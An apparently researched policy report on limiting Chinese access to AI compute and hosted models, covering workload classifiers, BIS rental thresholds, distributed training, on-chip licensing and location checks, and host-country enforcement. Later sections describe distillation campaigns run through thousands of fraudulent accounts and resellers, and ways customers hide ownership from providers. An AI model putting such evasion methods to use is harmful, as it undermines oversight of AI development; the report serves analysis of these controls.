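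Using 930 such recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, the researchers' classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. They also recorded four kinds of disguised training, which reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. When tested on each disguise after learning from the other three, a classifier caught at least 99% of the training for three disguises and 48% to 88% for the fourth. Adding a rule that detects when the model's weights change raised the result for the fourth to at least 98%. But the experiment used one chip, and an auditor would need physical access to every machine it checked, probably all the time.

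*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), a follow-up from November, instead has the customer declare what it will run. The detector learns what the declared work looks like, without any examples of training runs, so a provider would need to recognise only a departure from the declaration. Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, explores the harder case in which an auditor trusts neither the machine nor the chip, and looks for signs of use in how long calculations take and how memory behaves. Data-centre operators also have commercial reasons to sort jobs in this way. *Minos* (2026) groups jobs by their patterns of power use so that operators can manage electricity better.

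None of these methods identifies whose work a chip is doing. In the Sydney lease, a perfect classifier would show that the chips were training a model, but not whether the model was for Tencent. These two classifiers also can't show whether the exception for recommender systems applies, because they label both recommenders and chatbots as inference. Rahman and Tajdari mention a method that identifies different kinds of inference with 87% to 93% accuracy, but it makes the work take at least 13 times as long, which no paying customer would accept.

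### What 757 chips can do

BIS avoided most of these difficulties by counting capacity, so a provider doesn't have to work out what the chips are doing. To apply the threshold, it needs to know how many chips its covered customers can use, and that number is in the contract.

The same number gives an upper limit on what a customer could have trained. If the chips achieve 40% of their peak speed of 989.5 trillion operations a second, the 757 H100s that stay just below the threshold perform

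757 × 9.895 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10^17 operations per second.

Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, this comes to about 2.3 × 10^24 operations. Reaching 10^25, the level at which the European Union presumes a model poses systemic risk, would take about 13 months. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives training totals for well-known models, and the table shows how long each would take at the same speed. The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are outside estimates.

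| Training run or legal level | Operations | Time for 757 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4 months |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 | 13 months |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.2 years |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4 years |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 7 years |

An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a developer that trains with 8-bit arithmetic could roughly halve these times. BIS's measure multiplies speed by the length of the numbers in bits, so it is about the same in both cases.

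Developers rarely train for years even when they could, because chips and methods improve and budgets grow so quickly that a shorter run started later would produce a better model. Rahman calculates the longest run worth starting as one divided by the sum of the three growth rates. Computing power per dollar grows 1.37-fold a year, the efficiency of training methods threefold and spending 3.5-fold. In natural logarithms, these rates add up to about 2.67 a year, which gives a limit of about four and a half months.

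In that time, 757 H100s perform about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 needed and about a third of the European level of 10^25. A developer would need about 2,100 H100s to reach that level within the limit, and about 14,000 to match the training compute of GPT-5, a 2025 model.

BIS could have set the threshold many times higher if it had wanted only to stop Chinese companies from training leading models on rented chips. WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low". A low threshold makes more sense if BIS also worries about companies that adapt existing models or run them for large numbers of users, both of which take far fewer chips than training a new model. It also leaves a margin for customers that rent from more than one provider, since each provider's contract shows only some of the chips the customer rents.

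### Who sees the total

AI companies normally rent from several providers, so a provider has no reason to be suspicious just because a customer also rents elsewhere. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes both companies looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts to run their models while builders finish much larger ones, and notes that AI companies already spread their work among providers.

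Suppose a covered company rents 500 H100s from each of four unrelated providers. Each provider supplies 7.9 million TPP, below the 12 million threshold, but together they supply 31.7 million. The customer knows the total, but each provider knows only its own quarter, as does whoever sold it the servers. Nvidia may know how many chips all four have bought, but not who rents them, and BIS has no particular reason to ask.

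BIS partly addresses this problem with its "linked data centers" test, which adds up sites that pool their computing. The test covers "digitally-linked infrastructure, not just physically-linked infrastructure", according to BIS as quoted in The National Law Review. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a cluster that should clearly qualify. WhiteFibre joins two data centres 83 kilometres apart with 12 strands of optical fibre and offers them to customers as one machine. A single company sells the combined cluster and knows how large it is.

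The case of four unrelated providers is harder. If the customer uses its 2,000 chips to run four separate services, the test does not seem to apply, because the sites share no work. If it links the chips over the internet to train one model, they arguably operate as a single resource. But the customer's own software makes the link, so the providers may never learn of it, and a seller that doesn't know has not broken the rule. The test can therefore cover a linked group that one company assembles, but it will often miss one that only the customer knows about. It also treats equal amounts of computing power differently, depending on whether the chips work together.

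*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concludes that unless providers exchange information, they would find it difficult to detect a shared training run from the volume of data that leaves their machines and the addresses it goes to.

A government could collect the totals itself. Sastry and colleagues proposed that cloud providers and AI developers both report large-scale training, and officials could then compare the two figures. Such reporting works best when a few large companies own most of the data centres, but the known Chinese leases are often with smaller firms such as Datasection, Nscale and Indosat.

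American policy has already included something similar. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which his successor revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold for clusters of 10^20 operations per second, according to Ansari. That is about 100,000 H100s, or 133 times the BIS threshold. Ansari adds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on companies' self-reported figures, without an independent technical check.

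A register for the remote-access rule could be quite small. Each provider would report each customer's ultimate parent, the number and type of chips, and the dates, and BIS would add up the entries for each parent. Providers would not have to report customers' code or data, or monitor what the chips do. But the totals would be accurate only if providers knew each customer's real parent, so a customer that hid its parent from every provider would be left out of that parent's total.

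### Training across distant sites

How much the missing total matters for training depends on how well scattered chips can work together. In an ordinary cluster, the chips compare results after every step, which requires connections thousands of times faster than household broadband. Newer methods reduce that traffic by having each site train its own copy of the model on a different share of the data for many steps. The sites then exchange compressed summaries of what changed and average them. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* notes that the sites training INTELLECT-1, a 2024 model, synchronised only about once every 38 minutes.

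Rahman identifies Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters, as the largest published run of this kind, so Ansari's figure of 10 billion is out of date. The machines spent 94.5% of their time computing, so the slow connections hardly delayed them. But training took 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about a seventh of DeepSeek-V3's total and less than a hundredth of GPT-5's. The model performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. A single building with 757 H100s could do the same amount of computing in 19 days.

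Distance wastes computing power mainly because the copies drift apart between exchanges, so averaging them loses some of what each has learned. In the larger runs that Rahman modelled, this drift alone left between 15% and 90% of the computing power effective, and the long gaps between exchanges took away another 2% to 10%. Reaching 10^25 operations over ordinary broadband would cost about three times as much as in one cluster. A developer with a fixed budget would need about three times as long, so a 90-day run would take about nine months, twice as long as the longest run worth starting.

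Rahman projected these losses for models and numbers of copies many times larger than those in the experiments, which used models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies. Better methods could reduce the losses, and Google is among the companies working on them. Rahman concludes that a determined developer with enough money could already exceed the training thresholds in existing laws this way, and that technical monitoring alone would not prevent it. Chip registers, rewards for whistleblowers and inspections look more promising. A register works especially well here because scattered training wastes computing power and so needs more chips, which the register would count.

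Large companies avoid much of the penalty by building fast private links. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (2026) reports that the biggest clusters are outgrowing the power and cooling available at a single data centre, and that Google plans to treat a whole campus as one system. Even optical fibre adds delay over long distances, and busy links add congestion. Making distant sites work nearly as well as one cluster requires cables, special equipment and contracts between the sites. An investigator can look for all of these, and BIS's test for linked data centres fits them well. Sites linked only by the internet leave fewer traces but train models much less efficiently.

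Inference doesn't have this penalty. A company that wants to serve millions of users can split the work among many small rentals with little loss of efficiency, and the linked-sites test may never apply to it.

### Where a chip is and who uses it

Several proposals would build checks into the chips themselves. The simplest check verifies a chip's location. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that no other machine has. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes four milliseconds, the chip can be at most 600 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 17 milliseconds to reach a Singapore server. Repeating the test from servers in several cities narrows the area further.

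Such a check would be valuable against smuggling. It could have shown within hours whether the 50,000 chips missing from the count at Megaspeed were still in the countries where the company said it kept them. Rahman adds that the authorities would also be alerted if a large number of chips stopped responding.

The location check does not identify a remote user. It would correctly place the chips in Sydney, whoever was using them. Rahman and Tajdari likewise argue that registering and locating chips is not enough unless the regulator also knows what the chips are doing.

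Other designs would give a government some control over how chips are used. Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it holds a temporary licence, which its owner must renew with an authority. The authority could then stop a sold chip as a provider stops a rented one, which would remove much of the difference between selling chips and renting them out. But the authority would have to know whom to refuse, and for a rented chip this again depends on the provider's customer checks.

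A related design works like a prepaid electricity meter. Small circuits on the chip count down an allowance as the chip computes, and the chip stops when the allowance runs out. Ansari describes a version with 10,000 circuits, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 0.5% (400 million) of an H100's 80 billion transistors. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and an owner who wanted to change the readings could do so.

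No working prototype of the metering circuits existed when Ansari surveyed the field. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and another four years to get them into enough of the world's data centres. The chips that Chinese companies rent today don't have these controls.

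## Whether one country's rules can bind data centres in another

Today's chips have no built-in controls, so the remote-access rule has to work through the people who run them, most of whom are outside the United States. A Malaysian company in Johor answers to Malaysian courts and police, and BIS can't search its building or cancel its contracts. But BIS can influence the company's supply of American chips, so the rule's force abroad depends a good deal on how long foreign operators need them.

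### How American law follows a chip

Under the foreign direct product rule, US export regulations apply to advanced chips abroad because they are made with American technology. National Law Review reports that BIS kept the rule's worldwide version for advanced chips when it repealed the Diffusion Rule. According to WilmerHale, the remote-access rule also binds later owners, so a provider can't avoid it by buying its servers second-hand.

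The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can fine a foreign company, but it may struggle to collect if the company has no money or property in the United States. BIS can threaten the company's future supply without going to a foreign court, by refusing its next licence or putting it on the Entity List. It can also put pressure on the company's government. BIS warns that a country that tolerates evasion could face new licence requirements for chips, a lower standing in the American export control system, and import restrictions.

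Ordinary licensing already puts pressure on Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to National Law Review, BIS will consider how well each country's export controls work and how closely the country cooperates with it on enforcement. An honest Thai company could be denied a licence partly because Thai customs officers were lax, which would give the company a reason to complain to its own government.

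### Operators that already have their chips

Suppose a provider owns 2,304 B200s, rents them all to one Chinese company and has no plans to expand. At the rate in the Sydney lease, about $3.40 per chip-hour, the tenant pays the provider about $69 million a year. If the provider ignores the deadline of 17 February 2027, the machines will keep running.

The rule mentions only "future export restrictions" for such a provider. The Chinese law firm AnJie Broad, in *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), thinks BIS could also treat the continued service as an unauthorised change in the equipment's use, which could lead to fines or a place on the Entity List. The doubts about BIS's authority over existing services apply to that reading too, but a provider might not want to test it.

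Few operators can do without American suppliers for long, because chips break down and their software needs updates. The rule covers related software and technology as well as hardware, so a provider on the Entity List could lose support for machines it already owns. It would also have trouble competing as newer chips came out. By BIS's measure, a B300 has 3.4 times the processing power of an H100, so customers with a choice would have little reason to use a provider whose newest chips were H100s.

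A provider that exists to serve one tenant may not care about competing. It could collect three years' rent, about $206 million before costs, and then close. A large cloud company would risk all its future business for the same money. The threat of cutting off supply is therefore strongest against companies that would probably comply anyway, and weakest against small firms with one very large contract, like those in several of the known leases.

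BIS has even less leverage over a data centre that uses only Chinese chips, because it can't cut off the operator's supply. In May 2025 it issued guidance saying that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere could break American law, because Huawei had probably relied on American software or manufacturing equipment to make them. This might worry a provider that buys from both Huawei and Nvidia, but it is hard to see how BIS would enforce it against one that has given up on American suppliers. There can't be many such providers, though, while Chinese makers have so few chips to export.

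The rule covers only chips above certain performance limits, according to AnJie Broad, so not every foreign rental needs a licence. A provider could lawfully rent a whole data centre of weaker chips to a Chinese company. These chips would be poorly suited to training a large model, but might be adequate for running smaller ones.

### Nvidia's own limits

Nvidia can put more direct pressure on a foreign provider than BIS can, because it decides who gets its chips and needs no regulation to refuse. It has reportedly told partners worldwide that at least 51% of their services must go to non-Chinese firms, though the requirement applies only to new contracts. Tom's Hardware, drawing on the *Financial Times*, reports that Nvidia's sales and regional teams gave the instruction verbally, which would leave no text to check. The account rests partly on anonymous sources.

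"Services" could be measured in chips, hours or revenue. A provider that charges Chinese customers more could be within the limit by chips or hours but over it by revenue. Exempting existing contracts delays the limit's effect, since some Chinese companies have reserved capacity for five to seven years.

Nvidia has also more than halved its list of approved buyers in Asia, according to the same report. The cut reportedly encouraged more Chinese groups to lease chips abroad instead of buying them by other means, including smuggling. If so, limiting one route increased demand for another, as the sceptics would predict. But the cut also moved customers from irreversible sales to leases that a provider can end, which Egan and Heim would count as progress.

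Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tracking can't enforce the 51% limit on its own, because Nvidia would still need the provider's contracts to know what share of the machines serves Chinese customers.

Nvidia may be enforcing these limits because they currently cost it little. Customers want more chips than it can make, so if it refuses one order, it can sell those chips to someone else. Stricter rules of its own might also ease criticism in Congress. If supply catches up with demand, Nvidia will lose a sale each time it refuses an order. It has long argued for wider access to its chips, so it would probably then look for reasons to relax the limits.

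### What the host governments say

Malaysia has the most to lose in Southeast Asia, and its ministers have promised to cooperate with the United States. The second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply" in an interview reported in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. His government also promised to tell data centres not to host or serve the companies that the United States had blacklisted over Megaspeed.

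Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. Data centres and cloud projects made up 35% of the investments it approved in the first nine months of 2026. The bank CIMB estimates that the rule could reduce economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points in the worst case, which assumes six months of disruption and delays to a quarter of the capacity under construction. Since Malaysia's economy grew by 5.5% in the third quarter, it could probably afford to comply, and a ban on American chips would cost it much more.

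Identifying the tenants is harder than promising to comply. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told a newspaper his ministry doesn't yet know which customers of Malaysian data centres are based in China. In the same article, Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, said that operators had never had to disclose this and that most had promised their customers confidentiality. Some operators rent out only floor space and power, and may not know who uses the tenant's machines.

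According to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), the disclosure law that Johari proposed a few days before BIS acted is meant to change this. The duty to declare chips will apply only to those under US export controls, so a data centre using only Huawei processors would not appear in the figures. The government expects to bring a data-centre bill to Parliament in 2027, and the American deadline in February will probably pass before it becomes law.

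The ministry has been waiting for Washington to explain the rule. It will notify all 117 approved data-centre projects once it has the official requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Johari said he had received no evidence that tenants had re-exported chips illegally, and asked for names and shipping documents. The request is fair, because the government has to prove a case in its own courts, but it also lets a ministry that has spent years attracting data centres wait for others to act first.

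Singapore distinguishes between its own laws and other countries'. Its ministries said they do not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around foreign export controls, according to The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*. But Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, threatened to investigate companies that "violate Singapore's laws". Singapore's Megaspeed inquiry concerns suspected false declarations about servers, which are an offence there regardless of US rules. Renting chips to a Chinese company does not seem to be an offence in Singapore.

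That inquiry also suggests that a host country's willingness to cooperate isn't enough. Singapore began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025 and learned only around June that BIS was interested in it too, Teo said in CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*. Singapore then asked for help with the company's declarations but received very little information from the American server maker Super Micro. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* reports that Singapore's home ministry complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help. This complaint could become awkward for both countries because the United States now judges Singapore partly on its cooperation.

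Brazil's objection is about competition. The software association ABES, which represents about 2,000 companies, said the exemption for American-owned recipients could create unequal conditions, according to Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA para chips* (2026). The government set up a task force to measure the effect, and Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026) also reports that the government is still assessing it.

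Indonesian and Thai companies face the same disadvantage. Indosat, which rented its 32 racks to a Shanghai start-up, will need a licence for its next ones even if every customer is Indonesian. The White House has also named a Thai site in its accusations against Moonshot. A country in either position could comply to protect its chip supply, or look for another supplier to avoid depending on American permission. In 2026 only complying is practical on a large scale.

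### How much BIS can check

BIS has few people to check what foreign operators tell it. Its 2024 fiscal year budget of about $191 million covered every product it controls, from machine tools to rifles. Congress increased the budget for 2026, but BIS also has much more to do. In 2023 it had one export control officer, the official who inspects buyers abroad, for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. If that officer spent a week on each of Malaysia's 117 approved projects, the work would take more than two years and leave no time for other countries, such as Singapore. Many of the 117 projects, however, have no AI chips or no building yet.

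The rule reduces this work by making chip sellers collect the evidence, but it adds work elsewhere. Holland & Knight notes that BIS removed the Diffusion Rule's exception for small amounts of computing power, and the licence requirement for the five countries does not depend on who will use the chips. A Brazilian university that wants one server with eight H100s would apparently need a licence. If BIS receives many such applications, its staff will have less time for the few large leases that matter most. It could also be a problem that BIS has to enforce a rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote.

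With so few inspectors, BIS will depend on tips, host governments and companies afraid of losing supply. That could work reasonably well for finding a cluster of 10,000 chips, because so many people are involved in building one. It is much less likely to work for finding 758 H100s, which fit into 95 servers.

### Where Chinese customers could go

Whether a customer who loses access to a data centre in Malaysia can find one in another country, as sceptics expect, depends on what the rule requires there.

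| Location of the data centre | Licence to bring in advanced chips for local customers | Licence to give a covered company more than 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | Generally not needed | Needed |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Needed, except for American-owned recipients | Needed |
| United Arab Emirates | Needed, except for deals among approved companies | Needed |
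| United States | Not needed | Not needed under this rule |

Moonshot's reported talks with European providers followed the White House's accusation about the Thai site, which suggests that a customer might move quickly. Political pressure over one country may have been enough to make a Chinese developer turn to another continent. Tom's Hardware's figure of 8,000 or more chips comes from one unnamed source.

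But the talks took place before the remote-access rule, and nobody has reported a signed contract. A European provider now needs a licence for a cluster of that size, as a Thai one does. It also has to meet Nvidia's conditions. If Nvidia's reported limit counts chips, a provider that rented 8,000 chips to Moonshot would need another 8,327 for non-Chinese customers. Europe therefore offers little protection from American controls to a company that rents in its own name.

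A company that hides its identity might do better in Norway than in Malaysia. A locally owned provider in Malaysia has to apply for its chips whoever its customers are, which gives BIS a chance to ask questions. A provider in Norway can normally buy chips for supposedly Norwegian customers without applying, so BIS would learn of the true customer only if the seller did its checks well. The overall shift to Europe may therefore be small but consist mostly of the customers BIS would most like to find.

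The Gulf is less attractive to Chinese developers than its many new data centres suggest. Besides the special arrangement for the Emirates, the rule restores older licence requirements for several groups of countries, one of which includes Saudi Arabia and Qatar, according to Morrison Foerster. Gulf data centres need Washington's approval to expand, so a company there would take a large risk by secretly renting to a Chinese developer.

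National Law Review notes that the rule does not cover the United States, so the easiest legal option for Chinese companies is to rent computing power there. They have mostly preferred to rent elsewhere, though, and the United States may have little capacity to spare because American AI companies are searching hard for it too.

Some of the movement may be between owners rather than countries. American-owned companies will probably own a growing share of the chips in Johor and São Paulo, because they can bring chips into the five countries more easily. An American parent company has assets, staff and contracts that US courts can reach. The change that Brazil's software companies complain about could therefore make American rules easier to enforce abroad in a few years.

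### An agreement among governments

A government that controls the supply of chips can impose conditions on other countries without a treaty, but only while they need its chips. An international agreement would give host countries duties of their own. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most ambitious version, with a "Compute Pause Button" that could stop anyone from using more than a set amount of computing power to train a model.

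The proposal compares its system to taxation. Governments would first define the rules, as a tax code does. They would then prevent violations through licences and customer checks, much as employers withhold tax from wages, and punish any violations they discover. Finally, auditors would compare companies' reports with records of chips, users and computing jobs. The system would need a worldwide register of chips, limits on their production and export, and eventually controls inside the chips. An expert panel would revise the threshold, using tests of models' abilities to estimate how much developers can now do with less computing.

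A pause would have a different purpose from the BIS rule. It would bind American and Chinese developers alike, so China might have a reason to join, which it plainly doesn't have for a rule aimed at Chinese companies. The United States would have to accept inspections in its own data centres, which BIS has left out of even the present rule. Al Ramiah and colleagues set out what a pause would require without assuming that governments are ready for it, and they acknowledge that some of the hardware controls are not ready for use.

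A country outside such an agreement could undermine much of it. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, so an agreement covering 99% of them would leave out 200,000. About 2,100 H100s can perform 10^25 operations, which Al Ramiah and colleagues mention as a possible first ceiling, in four and a half months. The 200,000 could therefore carry out about 95 forbidden training runs at once. A higher ceiling would make this harder, but China has roughly 1.8 million H100-equivalents and, if it stayed outside the agreement, could exceed almost any ceiling the members might choose.

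Al Ramiah and colleagues take the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as one of their models, and its record is mixed. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and North Korea left, and all four are known or believed to have nuclear weapons. About 190 countries stayed in, and most of them have never tried to build any. An agreement with a few holdouts can slow the spread of a technology, but a pause on dangerous AI training needs broader participation, because a single developer outside it might cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

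A smaller agreement on rentals would be easier to reach. The known Chinese leases are in a handful of countries, including Australia, Japan, Malaysia, Indonesia and Norway. Those governments and the United States could keep a shared register of large rentals. They could start from Royce Tan's suggestion for Malaysia of a secure reporting system that protects commercial secrets.

How much a non-member would weaken this kind of agreement depends mainly on where it gets its chips. If Thailand stayed out, the members could refuse to sell it new ones, and its existing chips would matter less each year. China, however, could keep making its own. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies supplied about half the computing power that China owned in early 2026. Every new chip factory there reduces what the other governments could achieve by acting together.

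## Whether access to hosted models can be limited by place or nationality

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can refuse customers without a foreign government's help. But it knows much less about its customers than a company renting out 10,000 chips does. A typical user pays perhaps $20 a month, fills in a web form and never speaks to anyone at the company. Developers have to work out that user's location, and in one case in 2026 the user's nationality, from a few easily collected signals.

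### What a developer can check

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has some of the strictest checks. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* lists a phone number, a foreign credit card and a matching billing address among Anthropic's requirements. In April 2026 the company also began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie, usually because of what they wanted to do or because the account looked suspicious. The last two columns of the table are partly based on judgement.

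| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Where the connection seems to come from | Where the user is, if he connects through a relay |
| Phone number | Someone could receive a message at that number | Whether that person will use the account |
| Payment card | A bank accepted the cardholder as a customer | Whether the cardholder is the user |
| Photo ID and live selfie | The person on the document took part in the check | Who uses the account afterwards |
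| Company ownership | Who owns the shares on paper | Nominees, and whom the company works for |
| Behaviour | What the account does and which other accounts act like it | The user's name, location and nationality |

Only the identity document can show nationality directly, and often it doesn't. A driving licence normally shows where the holder lives, not their citizenship.

Combining the checks helps, because a person disguising an account has to make all the details match. But many honest users have details that don't match either. A Brazilian engineer who has just moved to Oslo may have a Norwegian address, a Brazilian card and a phone number from her last job in Portugal.

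### Rules about place and rules about ownership

OpenAI does not offer its models in China, Russia or Iran, among other countries. It warns that anyone who uses or resells them from an unsupported country may lose their account, according to *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic also excludes China. Until September 2025 its restriction depended mainly on where the customer was, so a Chinese company could use Claude through a subsidiary in another country.

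Anthropic then extended the restriction to companies controlled by owners in unsupported regions, wherever the companies operate. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says this includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force such firms to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they might use Claude to improve competing models. The Decoder reports that the *Financial Times* named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba as companies the change could affect. OpenAI and Google, by contrast, reportedly served Singapore subsidiaries of some such companies.

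Neither kind of rule depends on nationality, so a Chinese student in Berlin may use Claude, while a German engineer visiting Shanghai may not. The ownership rule is much more likely to work on a large company than on an individual. Alibaba can't build a product on Claude in its own name, and a large company takes a risk if its engineers depend on accounts that might be closed without warning. But it can still have someone else sign up. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* relays reports of resellers that set up shell companies abroad to sign business contracts. Chip providers have the same problem with small intermediaries.

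### Italy's month without ChatGPT

The best measurements of what people do when they lose access to a hosted model come from Italy. On 31 March 2023 the Italian data protection authority announced a block on ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The block began the next day and ended in late April, after OpenAI responded to the authority's objections. Other chatbots and programming assistants stayed available throughout.

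Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, treated Italy's sudden block on ChatGPT as an experiment. They followed about 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared the change in Italians' output after the block began with the change over the same days in Austria and France, where ChatGPT still worked. On the first two working days, Italians who listed an employer or other organisation were about half as likely as before to release a finished version of a program. The difference then disappeared. Users who listed no organisation showed no clear effect.

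The economists' later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), replaced the estimate of a 50% fall, which people still cite. It used data on more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and counted more kinds of work. It compared Monday to Thursday of the week before the block with the same days of the week after. Overall output did not change significantly. Italians were about a third less likely to resolve a reported software problem on a given day, but those with newer accounts became more productive, and were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days after the block. Possible explanations are that ChatGPT's wrong answers had been slowing beginners down, or that it had been distracting them.

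*Beyond Code* (2025) studied the same block and found an immediate 8.7% fall in developers' productivity. So it isn't clear whether the block reduced output overall, though a 50% fall now looks unlikely.

The evidence on anonymising networks is more consistent. Kreitmeir and Raschky used data from other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the block. Google searches about VPNs were 52.2 points above that estimate on the first working day and averaged 20.6 points above it over the whole working week. These points are on Google's scale, where 100 is a country's busiest day in the period, so they don't show what share of Italians searched for a VPN. One of two measures of Tor use rose by about 9.4% over the week, and the other hardly changed. *Beyond Code* also reports a jump in VPN searches, which fell back to their old level once the block ended.

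Many Italians clearly looked for a way around the block, and some presumably found one. Nobody knows how many, because people who searched for a workaround did not necessarily use one, and many employers forbid such tools on office computers. If everyone had got through immediately, the block should not have affected anyone's work. It probably did keep some people out for a few days, even though ChatGPT was free, nobody threatened users with punishment and most people expected the block to end. Others may have switched to a rival tool.

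### The accounts behind the distillation campaigns

The Italian users who wanted a chatbot back needed only one account each, but a company that wants to copy a model needs far more. It can send the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method known as distillation. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from doing it with Claude.

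On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude. The table draws on Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts sought | What tied the accounts to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and request data that led to particular researchers |
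| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers, image recognition | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools | Request data, technical infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

MiniMax accounts for nearly 80% of the exchanges and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for about 1%. Anthropic also compared network addresses and, in some cases, heard from other companies that had seen the same users on their systems. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected almost half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

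A small number of exchanges can still be useful to a competitor. VentureBeat reports that in 2025 university researchers used distillation to build a reasoning model in 26 minutes, with less than $50 of computing. We can't infer from this how much DeepSeek gained from its 150,000 exchanges.

In the days after the accusation, neither VentureBeat nor *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) carried a reply from the three companies. In the summer, American officials later accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build its Kimi K3. China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had done this and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The two claims don't quite contradict each other, since a company can distil its own models, but the second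 makes the denial less convincing.

Anthropic's account calls for caution because it published its conclusions without the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. The company also wants tighter chip controls, and used the campaigns to argue that Chinese progress depends partly on American models and so doesn't prove that the controls have failed. Much of the public reaction was about hypocrisy. Lichtenberg notes that Anthropic had itself agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. This may affect how much sympathy Anthropic deserves, but not whether the campaigns took place.

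The number of accounts is also less informative than it seems. The developers reached Claude through resellers, and one reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic says this network mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers. Qian argues that Anthropic and the White House, in a memo that followed in April, mistook a large market of ordinary buyers for a system built for a few laboratories. Both views could be partly right if a laboratory bought access from the same sellers as everyone else.

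Lichtenberg reported no lawsuits against the three companies. VentureBeat explains that copyright law offers little help because it is unclear whether anyone owns a model's answers. A claim for breach of contract would be simpler, but hard to enforce in another country against someone who signed up under a false name.

Closing the accounts did not end the problem. Kundu reports in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* that Anthropic told two senators in June that people linked to Alibaba had exchanged 28.8 million messages with Claude through 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. If that is correct, this campaign extracted more in 45 days than the three earlier campaigns combined, after Anthropic had announced new defences and begun its identity checks.

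### What the resale market sells

Six of about 30 tenants in one Beijing office building sell access to Claude and other foreign models, according to The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. Their customers include students, professors, hobbyists and professional programmers. Qian found prices 70% to 90% below Anthropic's own. These buyers appear to pay less than permitted customers do, which undermines any argument that restrictions work by making evasion expensive.

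Some people who buy access through unofficial resellers don't get what they pay for. Zhang and colleagues, security researchers in Germany, made the most careful study of this market. They started with 2,113 papers with published code from two leading AI conferences. Of these, 92 used commercial language models, 21 of them through an unofficial reseller. They then traced the resellers' addresses to other code and found 17 such services used in 187 papers. Most of these papers' authors worked in places such as China, where the official services are restricted. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the 17 services.

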